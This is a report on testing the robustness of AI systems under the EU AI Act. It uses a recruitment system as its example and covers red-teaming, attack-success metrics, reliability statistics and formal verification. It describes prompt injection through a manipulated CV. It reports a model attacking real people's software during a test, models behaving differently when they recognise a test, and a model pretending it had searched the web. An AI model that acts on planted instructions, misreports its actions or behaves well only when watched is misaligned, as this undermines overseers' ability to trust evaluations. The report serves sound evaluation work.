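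A judge's errors can also make equally robust systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge tends to miss successes on one system and raise false alarms on the other, the reported rates could be 46% and 60%. Andriushchenko and colleagues got opposite rankings of two real models from two judges. The measured success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

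Judges often differ because nobody has written down what counts as a successful attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge. The researchers applied eight judges from this literature to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The reported attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

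One judge rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while another rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama 2). Only the second difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it arose largely because the judge wrongly flagged refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. A human annotator found little difference between the models (4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3). These labels came from one person, so they can serve as a reference point but may not all be correct.

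Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues distinguish between following an instruction and causing harm. Suppose a manipulated CV tells the recruitment system to accept the applicant and praise her. The system praises her in its written reason but correctly rejects her, so it has followed only part of the instruction. Under the criterion in the table, this would not be a success, although a provider that cares about truthful reasons should probably record it separately.

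The success rate also depends on the cutoff used. One judge in the study scored responses from 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6% when the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as successes, but 1.3% when they counted only the maximum score, as some papers do.

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for anyone who wants to compare success rates:

- define what the rate measures, for example with a probabilistic threat model;
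- choose quantities whose comparison would support the intended conclusion;
- check that complying with each base prompt would really meet the success criterion;
- report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method, and correct for them where they differ.

The recruitment provider needs this advice even if it never compares itself with a competitor, because reporting that an update reduced the attack success rate from 20% to 8% compares two versions of its system. The reduction is meaningful only if the goals, number of attempts, effort and judge's error rates stayed the same, or if the provider adjusted for the differences.

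### How repetition turns 1% into 63%

If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With a 1% chance per attempt, the result depends almost entirely on the number of attempts.

| Attempts per goal | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
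| 392 | 98% |

A red team could therefore correctly report either 1% or 63% for the same system. Which figure matters depends on how many attempts a real attacker gets. Limiting applications per person could protect the recruitment system considerably, but the provider would have to show that applicants cannot get around the limit with new email addresses.

The formula assumes that every goal has the same 1% chance. If attacks instead always succeeded for one goal in 100 and never for the others, the average chance per attempt would still be 1%, but the share of goals achieved would stay at 1% even after 100 attempts at each. Real systems lie between these two cases, so testers cannot reliably calculate the rate for 100 attempts from the average for one. They have to make the repeated attempts and record the result of each.

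Repeated attempts also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. A judge might wrongly flag 1% of the responses from a system that never fails. If the team makes 100 attempts at each goal and the false alarms are independent, it will wrongly count about 63% of the goals as achieved. A reader could not tell this system from one that really fails on 1% of attempts.

People can correct this with modest effort. With 100 goals and 100 attempts at each, the judge would raise about 100 false alarms among 10,000 responses. Recruiters could check them all in a little over eight hours, at five minutes each. This would remove the false alarms but not reveal attacks that the judge missed, so recruiters should also check a random sample of the responses it did not flag.

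### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

If a red team finds no failures, the system may be robust, or the team may have been small, inexperienced or hurried, or may have looked in the wrong places. Random tests without a failure can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but a red team's tests cannot, because they are not a random sample.

The effort put into red-teaming has varied widely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises, including those for GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. In the exercises that used crowdworkers or visitors to a live event, people spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Two other exercises lasted six to seven months. There was no standard for disclosing such details. Under time pressure, some crowdworkers kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce,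 so more complex risks could go untested.

The instructions a red team receives also affect what it finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They then adapted instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and had a language model use them to attack five models, including itself, which produced 20,812 valid results. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of the behaviour to look for, and 14.4% when they did not. Against GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5% of the time when they named a narrower type of physical harm, because the narrower instructions triggered more refusals.

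Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. The effect of examples is less certain, because the original instructions that included examples also differed in other ways from those that did not. The main experiment used only one attacking model and one automated judge, but the main patterns held when the researchers repeated it with a more advanced model as attacker and as target. They conclude that "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

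A red team told to get unqualified people accepted by the recruitment provider's system might never notice that the system rejects qualified ones. For example, a defence against manipulated CVs might reject a security specialist because her honest CV describes her work on attacks against language models. The attack success rate would not count this error, and a stricter defence could lower that rate while wrongly rejecting more people like her.

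Who is on the team also limits what it covers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of red-teaming as covering all the ways a system can cause harm. It reports criticism that in-house teams fall short because they know too much about the system, lack diversity or use the developer's categories of harm instead of those that users would recognise. A team of software engineers might test for hidden text but overlook the legitimate ways career advisers help people rewrite their CVs.

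A report may also cover the wrong thing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teams focus too much on how models behave and too little on the applications built around them. Article 55(1) of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but this concerns systemic risks, as *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) notes. The supplier's report might therefore describe months of testing on weapons and cyberattacks but no tests with CVs. The recruitment provider has to test its own system, including the software that reads the files.

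The provider could check how good its red team is by planting ten known weaknesses in a copy of the system. If the testers then find nothing in the real system, that is weak evidence of robustness if they found only three of the planted weaknesses, and stronger evidence if they found nine. Even then, unknown weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

Stronger attacks tailored to particular defences have overturned earlier claims of robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) do not expect any provider to be able to guarantee full protection, because attackers adapt.

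### Ordinary faults need other tests

Red-teaming mostly tests resistance to deliberate attacks, the subject of Article 15(5), but it may not cover everything in that paragraph. Testers who only submit CVs can find inputs that mislead the model, but they will learn little about tampering with training data or theft of confidential information, which paragraph 5 also mentions.

Nolte and colleagues associate Article 15(4) with unintentional causes of failure, such as noise and changes in the data. A red team can look for these failures too, for instance by rewording an honest CV, but its success rate would not show how often they affect real applicants. Most applicants are not trying to deceive anyone, but Punzi and colleagues note that extracting information from CVs remains difficult because people use such varied layouts, wording and visual elements.

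*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators define robustness by specifying which aspect of performance should remain stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. For example, the recruitment provider could require that recall fall by no more than two percentage points when applicants submit scans instead of digital files. Unlike "robust to poor-quality documents", this requirement specifies what testers should measure.

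Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical image classifiers to show how much the appropriate tests can differ. Researchers used six kinds of attack to test a system that detects kidney cancer in tissue images. They trained another system, which detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, on images from a hospital in China and also tested it on images from the United States. That second test involved no attacker, so a red-team report on the tuberculosis system could have missed the problem of handling images from a new source.

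The table shows how the provider could test for ordinary faults. Metamorphic testing, mutation testing and tests for distribution shift come from Tamponi and colleagues. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists stress testing and controlled fault injection among its methods for Article 15.

| Problem | Test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The same CV in another layout or file format | Metamorphic testing: make a change that should not affect the decision | Share of decisions that change |
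| Blurred scans and typing errors | Add increasing amounts of noise to the same applications | Loss of recall at each level |
| Contradictory dates or missing pages | Mutation testing: insert small, known faults | Share of faults that the system detects |
| Vacancies in an unfamiliar occupation | Distribution-shift testing: use applications unlike those used in development | Difference in accuracy and recall |
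| Ten times the usual number of applications | Stress testing | Delays, lost files and changed decisions |
| An outage at the language model's supplier | Controlled fault injection: cut the connection in a test environment | Whether the backup plan works |

Many of these tests run a fixed set of applications with and without the disturbance and compare the results. Suppose the system accepts 90 of 100 qualified applicants from their digital files but only 78 from scans of the same CVs. The 12-point loss shows how much scanning affects results in ordinary use, which even the most skilful attack cannot show.

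The provider still needs to know how common scans are. If they make up 5% of applications and qualified applicants submit them as often as others do, a 12-point loss lowers overall recall by 0.6 points. The loss would fall entirely on people who submit scans, perhaps because they have no computer, even though the overall drop might look acceptable.

### What red-teaming finds that fixed tests miss

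The provider can only write the tests in that table for problems it has already thought of. In red-teaming, a tester can notice something odd, follow it up and discover a kind of failure that nobody had anticipated. Feffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed six exercises, and in all of them red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They consider red-teaming valuable but warn that treating it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

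Red teams can also test how the parts of a system work together. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), based on Microsoft's experience, describes the aim of red teaming as going beyond model safety benchmarks by imitating real attacks on complete systems. In the recruitment system, the language model might handle a strange CV correctly when given clean text, but a benchmark that started from clean text would not detect a page dropped by the program that extracts it.

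When testers find a failure, the provider can turn it into a fixed test and run it after every update. The test should include variations, because a system that resists one manipulated CV may still accept another that uses the same trick in different words. Passing these tests shows that known failures have not returned, but finding new ones requires more red-teaming.

Developers also have to act on what red-teamers find. None of the six exercises led to a decision to withhold a model, and Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether developers had dealt with the problems adequately. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compares this with traditional cybersecurity, where the testers and the organisation being tested agree on the goals, threat model, rules and reporting requirements. The testers must demonstrate each weakness and make a fair case for its importance, and the organisation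 must work with them to fix it.

### What a report needs to contain

Article 15 does not mention red-teaming or specify what a red-team report should contain, though the red-teaming standard that ISO/IEC is developing, 42119-7, may make reports more uniform. The table combines recommendations from the studies above with those in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for protecting AI companies against attack. The agenda calls for specifying the team's size, expertise, access and time, and for incentives that reward thorough work over minimal compliance.

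| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| System | Version, supplier's model, instructions and safeguards in place during the test |
| Threat model | Who the attackers are, what they want, what they know and how many attempts they get |
| Success criterion | The written definition, any cutoff, and who or what applied it |
| Team | Size, relevant expertise, independence from the provider and incentives |
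| Effort and access | Hours, computing resources, number of attempts and access to the system's internal workings |
| Instructions | The exact text, or a detailed description if the text is too sensitive |
| Coverage | What the team tested, how much effort each area received and what it knowingly left out |
| Examples | Steps to reproduce each failure, how often it recurs and how serious it is |
| Rates | How the team sampled goals, how it combined attempts, the uncertainty and the judge's error rates |
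| Response | What the provider changed, who was responsible and what a new round of attacks found |

A report that offers only examples can omit the row on rates. When a provider cites a clean result as evidence of robustness, the rows on team, effort, access, instructions and coverage matter most, because without them an authority cannot tell a careful search from a quick one.

The row on the response should include its side effects. After the provider blocks a manipulation, it should rerun its ordinary accuracy tests to see whether the system now rejects more honest applicants. The testers should also know about the new defence and have time to adapt to it, since real attackers may eventually learn about it.

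Publishing all of this would help attackers. Only three of the six exercises in the 2024 review had published specific examples of harmful behaviour, partly because of concerns about misuse. But the provider can give an authority the full report and employers a shorter one. Employers can do without the manipulated CVs, but they need to know, for example, that five testers spent three weeks on English-language office applications and never tried a scanned document.

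## How many tests would it take to rule out rare failures?

Random tests that find no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate, which a red team's tests cannot do, but the limit is often higher than people expect. For example, the recruitment system might accept an applicant's CV in one layout and reject the same CV in another, which would be hard to defend to her. The provider tests 3,000 randomly chosen past applications in their original layout and in a second one, and no decision changes. It wants to know how many of next year's 100,000 applicants could still get a different decision because of their layout.

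### The rule of three

If a share *p* of applications would flip in this way, one test comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

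*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1%, so the evidence is compatible with anywhere from zero to 100 flipped decisions a year.

| Highest failure rate claimed | Failures among 100,000 applications | Clean tests needed | If the judge catches 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 300 | 375 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 3,750 |
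| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 37,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 300,000 | 375,000 |

The last column applies to failures that are harder to spot. A simple program can compare two decisions without missing any flips. But if the failure is a written reason that invents a criminal record, the provider probably needs an automated judge to detect it. If the judge catches only a share *s* of failures, the provider sees them at a rate of *s* × *p*, so the number of tests needed rises to 3 / (*s* × *p*). The judge in the earlier table caught a third of the unsound reasons, so using it would raise the number of tests in the last row to 900,000.

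Passing such a test is also harder than meeting the claim. A system that failed on average once in 100,000 applications would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 2.8 million. The provider could instead decide in advance to allow one failure, but it would then need about 474,000 tests to support the same claim.

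### When the arithmetic holds

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use, that the system does not change, and that every failure is recognised. Any of these assumptions can be false without the test results showing it.

Suppose the provider reaches 300,000 tests by trying each of 1,000 CVs in 300 layouts. If flips happen mostly to borderline applicants, whatever the layout, these tests provide little more information than 1,000 independent tests would. The bound is then nearer 0.3%, or 300 applicants a year.

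Repairs can also undermine earlier test results. If the provider finds a flip on test 200,000 and rewrites the program that reads the files, the first 199,999 clean results came from the old version of the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make software worse by an unlimited amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing it cause a failure. On the strictest reading, the count of clean tests restarts at zero after each repair. The same applies when the supplier updates its language model before the tests are finished.

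Representative tests are probably the hardest to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, citing operating systems that fail far more often at some sites than at others.

### Drawing tests from real use

The most direct way to get representative tests is to replay real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how common each would be after release. Once the model was released, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

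The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. However, for GPT-5.4, the method did not beat the naive forecast that every rate would stay the same, largely because many rates barely changed.

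The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The recruitment provider should therefore test old applications with the same file reader, instructions and settings that it uses for live ones.

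A new provider has no old applications to replay. Williams and colleagues substituted a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 and found an average error factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They tested ordinary chat, so their result does not show that borrowed CVs would work as well. Still, a rough forecast from a pilot employer's applications would be better than one from invented CVs.

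The rule of three still applies when tests replay real use. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

### Why engineers doubt that testing can show very high reliability

Aviation engineers met this problem long before language models. A common requirement for passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period of perfect working can show about such a requirement. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive the chance of surviving a further period *t* after a clean period *t*₀:

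chance of no failure = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so software that has run for any length of time without failing has only an even chance of running as long again without a failure. Establishing a median of a billion hours to the next failure would therefore require observing a billion hours without one. By the same formula, 3,000 tests without a flip give the recruitment system only about a 3% chance of getting through a year's 100,000 applications without one.

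Finding and fixing faults helps less over time because the faults that show up most often are removed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 repairs, and the total testing time was 22 times that average. After 130 repairs the average had risen to 1,054 units, but the total testing time was 70 times the new average. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

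At NASA, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made a similar calculation for self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

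The provider could instead combine two mediocre systems, but it would need to show that they fail independently. If they did, and each flipped one decision in 1,000, both would flip on the same application only once in a million. Butler and Finelli consider independence impossible to justify by experiment at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the assumption tends to be false because some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program makes a failure by the other more likely. For example, two language models could easily both fail on the same three-column CV.

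Engineering practice has supported these arguments. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises the difficulty of using it to demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The recruitment provider has a much easier task than an aircraft maker, though. It needs to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000, not one in a billion, and Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. In their example, a system with ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, but one with a single input a day would need about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. The recruitment system gets an application about every five minutes. At two seconds a test, 300,000 tests would take about a week. Getting the test cases would be harder, because the provider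 would need 300,000 different applications, about as many as the system receives in three years. Someone would also have to check the results for any failure that a program cannot detect.

### Getting by with fewer tests

One reply to the pessimists is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Suppose the system strips every file down to plain text before the language model sees it, and the provider is 90% sure that this makes layout flips impossible. Conservative Bayesian methods use a partial belief like this and assume the worst about everything else. Here the worst case is that, if the provider is wrong, the true rate sits just above the limit *b* that it wants to rule out, where clean tests are least able to expose it. With an initial confidence of θ (theta), the confidence after *n* clean tests is at least

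θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − *b*)^*n*)

With θ at 90% and *b* at one in 100,000, the provider reaches 95% confidence after about 75,000 clean tests instead of 300,000. With θ at 50%, it needs about 294,000, so a weak belief barely reduces the testing needed. With θ at 95%, it needs no tests, because the prior belief alone supplies the 95% confidence.

The 90% therefore needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development method by its record. After *n* successes in *n* projects, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), so eight earlier products that all succeeded would give 90%. But the provider would have to know that all eight met the one-in-100,000 limit and that the new product resembles them, and few companies could show either. A mathematical guarantee about part of the system, if available, could provide a stronger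 starting point.

For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling the cases most likely to fail, then correcting for the over-sampling. Suppose 2% of applications have complicated layouts, and every flip occurs among them. The provider could then support a bound of 1 in 100,000 with only 6,000 clean tests, all on complicated layouts, because a bound of 1 in 2,000 for 2% of applications is 1 in 100,000 overall. That is one-fiftieth of the original 300,000 tests, but it depends entirely on the assumption that the other 98% never flip. Checking that assumption by random testing would take nearly all of the original 300,000 tests.

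Mechanical engineers can sometimes avoid this difficulty by overloading a part, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software usually lacks this continuity. A system that copes with the most cluttered CV in the collection may still fail on a plain one with an unusual character. Littlewood and Strigini see stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs. It is worth doing for that reason, but it provides only weak evidence for a failure rate.

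*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a more ambitious alternative, extrapolating from near misses. A single run shows only whether the model failed that time, but by running the same input many times, or by reading the model's output probabilities directly, a tester can estimate that input's chance of causing a failure. Most inputs have a tiny chance, but the highest chances found in a test grow fairly regularly as the number of inputs increases. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to a much larger number of inputs.

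In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −ln(*p*) by a constant factor, where *p* is now the failure chance of the worst input one would expect to meet. Suppose the worst in 100 applications has a 0.1% chance of a flip on any run, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The factor is then two thirds, and the forecast continues like this:

| Number of applications | Chance of a flip for the worst one | Source |
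|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 5% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 13% | Forecast |

Even if the provider had seen no flips in single runs of those 1,000 applications, it would still have a warning that flips could occur next year.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, using Claude models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the results and not just the extreme ones, was too low 72% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers,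 Jones and colleagues' method predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and was right in 75% of cases.

A tenfold error is tolerable when deciding whether to investigate further, but it is too large to support a claimed failure rate of one in 100,000, because the true rate could be one in 10,000. The method also assumes that test inputs and real-world inputs come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ.

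### When a model recognises the test

Every method so far fails if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. The tests then no longer represent real use, however carefully the provider chose them, and adding more of the same does not help. For example, a model might recognise 99% of the tests and never fail on those, even though it would fail on similar applications in real use. A run of 300,000 tests without a failure would then contain only 3,000 informative ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000.

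Language models can often tell tests from real use when asked. Researchers usually measure this by showing a model a mixture of test and real transcripts, then calculating the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 in 2025, and up to 0.95 for transcripts in which the model worked as an agent. Li and colleagues' own scores for 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. The two studies used different transcripts, so their figures do not show a trend over time. Part of the signal was also accidental, since which model had written a real transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

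Williams and colleagues got a starker result with GPT-5.2. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations looked much more like real ones, which is another reason to test on past applications instead of invented CVs.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it if it does. The UK AI Security Institute faced all of these problems when it investigated an incident in July 2026, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a cybersecurity test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which the institute released in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how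 often they tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer.

The newer models had much lower attack rates, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards, although it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently credit the lower attack rates to better-behaved models. The new models may be safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test, and we cannot tell which from the attack rates alone.

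A test could also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks nothing is real might take risks that it would avoid elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. But during the original incident, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

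A model may also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, and found that all six represented tests and real use differently somewhere inside the network. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which changing such internal signals also changed safety-related behaviour, so the distinction can matter even when the model never mentions it.

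All this evidence comes from chat, coding and safety tests, not from screening job applications. There is no obvious reason for a model to handle layouts more carefully when an application looks like a test, so the risk for the recruitment provider is probably smaller than for a developer testing for sabotage. The provider can still reduce it with little effort by using real past applications, sending them through the live product without test labels or fake names, and mixing them with current ones. It can then ask a language model to pick out the tests. If that model does no better than chance, test recognition is unlikely to have distorted the results much.

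### Which legal claims ordinary tests can support

Most of the figures the Act requires concern errors common enough to measure with hundreds or a few thousand tests. The limits above apply only to claims about rare failures.

| Claim | Example for the recruitment system | Test that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared accuracy, Articles 13 and 15(3) | 90% of decisions are correct, within two points | 1,000 independent applications |
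| Threshold set in advance, Article 9(8) | The system rejects at most 5% of qualified applicants | 400 qualified applicants, of whom it rejects no more than 12 |
| Resilience to a common fault, Article 15(4) | Scanning lowers recall by at most two points | About 1,000 qualified applicants, each tested in both formats, if few decisions change |
| Acceptable remaining risk, Article 9(5) | At most one applicant in 100,000 gets a different decision because of layout | 300,000 clean tests, or fewer with strong evidence from elsewhere |

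These sample sizes assume that the applications are representative and the labels are correct. They also apply to each group separately, so 50 tests without a failure on applicants over 60 would still leave a failure rate of up to 6% possible in that group. The results describe the system only as it was on the day of the test.

A provider that cannot find the evidence to support a claimed rate of one in 100,000 could instead declare that it saw no layout flips in 3,000 tests and that the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The Act sets no figure that would rule this out, although an authority could still find the risk too high.

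Catching a rare failure is sometimes easier than proving that it is rare. With about twice the computation, the recruitment system could process every live application in two layouts and send any with differing results to a recruiter. This would miss flips that only a third layout would reveal, but it fits Article 15(4), which requires resilience but not a failure rate.

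## Can robustness be proved mathematically?

Tests cover only the inputs someone tries. For some neural networks, researchers can instead prove that no input in a defined set will change the output. The recruitment provider's language model is far too large for most of these methods, but its system may also contain smaller networks. Suppose one of them labels each scanned page as a CV, a certificate or a cover letter. The provider wants to prove that slight differences in scanning cannot change the label.

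The property that researchers most often prove is local robustness. A network *F* is locally robust at an input *x*, within a distance ε (epsilon), if

*F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every *x*′ whose distance from *x* is at most ε

An image is a list of pixel values, here from 0 for black to 1 for white. The distance between two images is usually either the largest difference in any one pixel value, written ℓ∞, or the square root of the sum of the squared differences, written ℓ2.

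Testing cannot establish local robustness, because there are too many inputs to try. If each pixel of a tiny 1,000-pixel scan can become one shade lighter, become one shade darker or stay the same, the scan has 3^1000 versions, a number with 478 digits. If a tester draws a million of them at random and the label never changes, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it changes for at most about three versions in a million. That may be good enough for accidental noise, but an attacker needs only one version that changes the label and will search for it systematically. A proof of local robustness shows that no such version exists.

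### What ISO/IEC 24029 covers

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover robustness in their 24029 series. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys three groups of methods. With statistical methods, the evaluator measures performance on a sample of inputs and calculates a level of confidence. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, for example in a trial with real applicants. With formal methods, the evaluator proves that a property holds for every input in a set.

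Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) covers formal methods. It explains that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. The evaluator builds a mathematical model that captures everything the network can do, states the requirement mathematically, and then applies a formal method. The method proves that the requirement is met, finds a counterexample, or is inconclusive.

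Evaluators following the standard define the set of inputs by setting limits on attributes, such as rotation by up to five degrees. The standard also distinguishes local robustness from global robustness, which holds for all possible inputs. Global requirements are easier to write when each input has a clear meaning, as in a system that warns aircraft of collisions. It is much harder to specify which lists of pixel values are valid scans of a CV. Evaluators therefore usually prove local robustness for one image at a time, and each proof covers only inputs close to that image.

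ISO/IEC list the first edition of part 2, from August 2023, as the published version. BSI put the label "EN", which marks European standards, on a draft in 2022. The published British edition, *Artificial intelligence (AI). Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), does not have that label. This suggests that the European standards bodies, which helped prepare the text, had not adopted it when BSI published the British edition in August 2024.

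### A proof for a very small network

One way to prove local robustness is to send the whole set of inputs through the network at once, as intervals. Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two neurons:

*a* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*b* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

The network outputs "CV" if *a* − *b* is greater than 0.45. For *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, *a* is 1.0 and *b* is 0.2. The difference is 0.8, so the output is "CV". The table shows what happens when each input can rise or fall by up to ε.

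| Quantity | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| *x*₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| *a* | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| *b* | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| *a* − *b*, calculated from the intervals | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| *a* − *b*, true range | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

For ε = 0.05, *a* − *b* cannot fall below 0.6, so the answer stays "CV" for infinitely many inputs. Proving this takes only a few additions and subtractions.

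For ε = 0.1, the calculated lower limit is 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the method is inconclusive. The answer is actually safe, because the true value never falls below 0.6. The calculation misses this because it combines the lowest *a* with the highest *b*, although no single input produces both. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" when they badly overestimate the range, but says they work well in practice.

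A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, can often fix this by splitting the problem. If it treats *x*₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.7 as separate cases, the lower limit is 0.5 in both, and the proof succeeds. It can also split the problem by whether a neuron's sum is positive.

Splitting is also the main reason that the computation needed grows so fast with network size. Each round can double the number of cases, so 30 rounds could produce more than a billion. Larger networks have more neurons to split on, and the overestimates tend to grow from layer to layer. Even without splitting, the verifier has to pass bounds through every layer, which takes time and memory. In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) consider interval methods infeasible for complex architectures or inputs with very many values.

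### What verifiers managed in 2026

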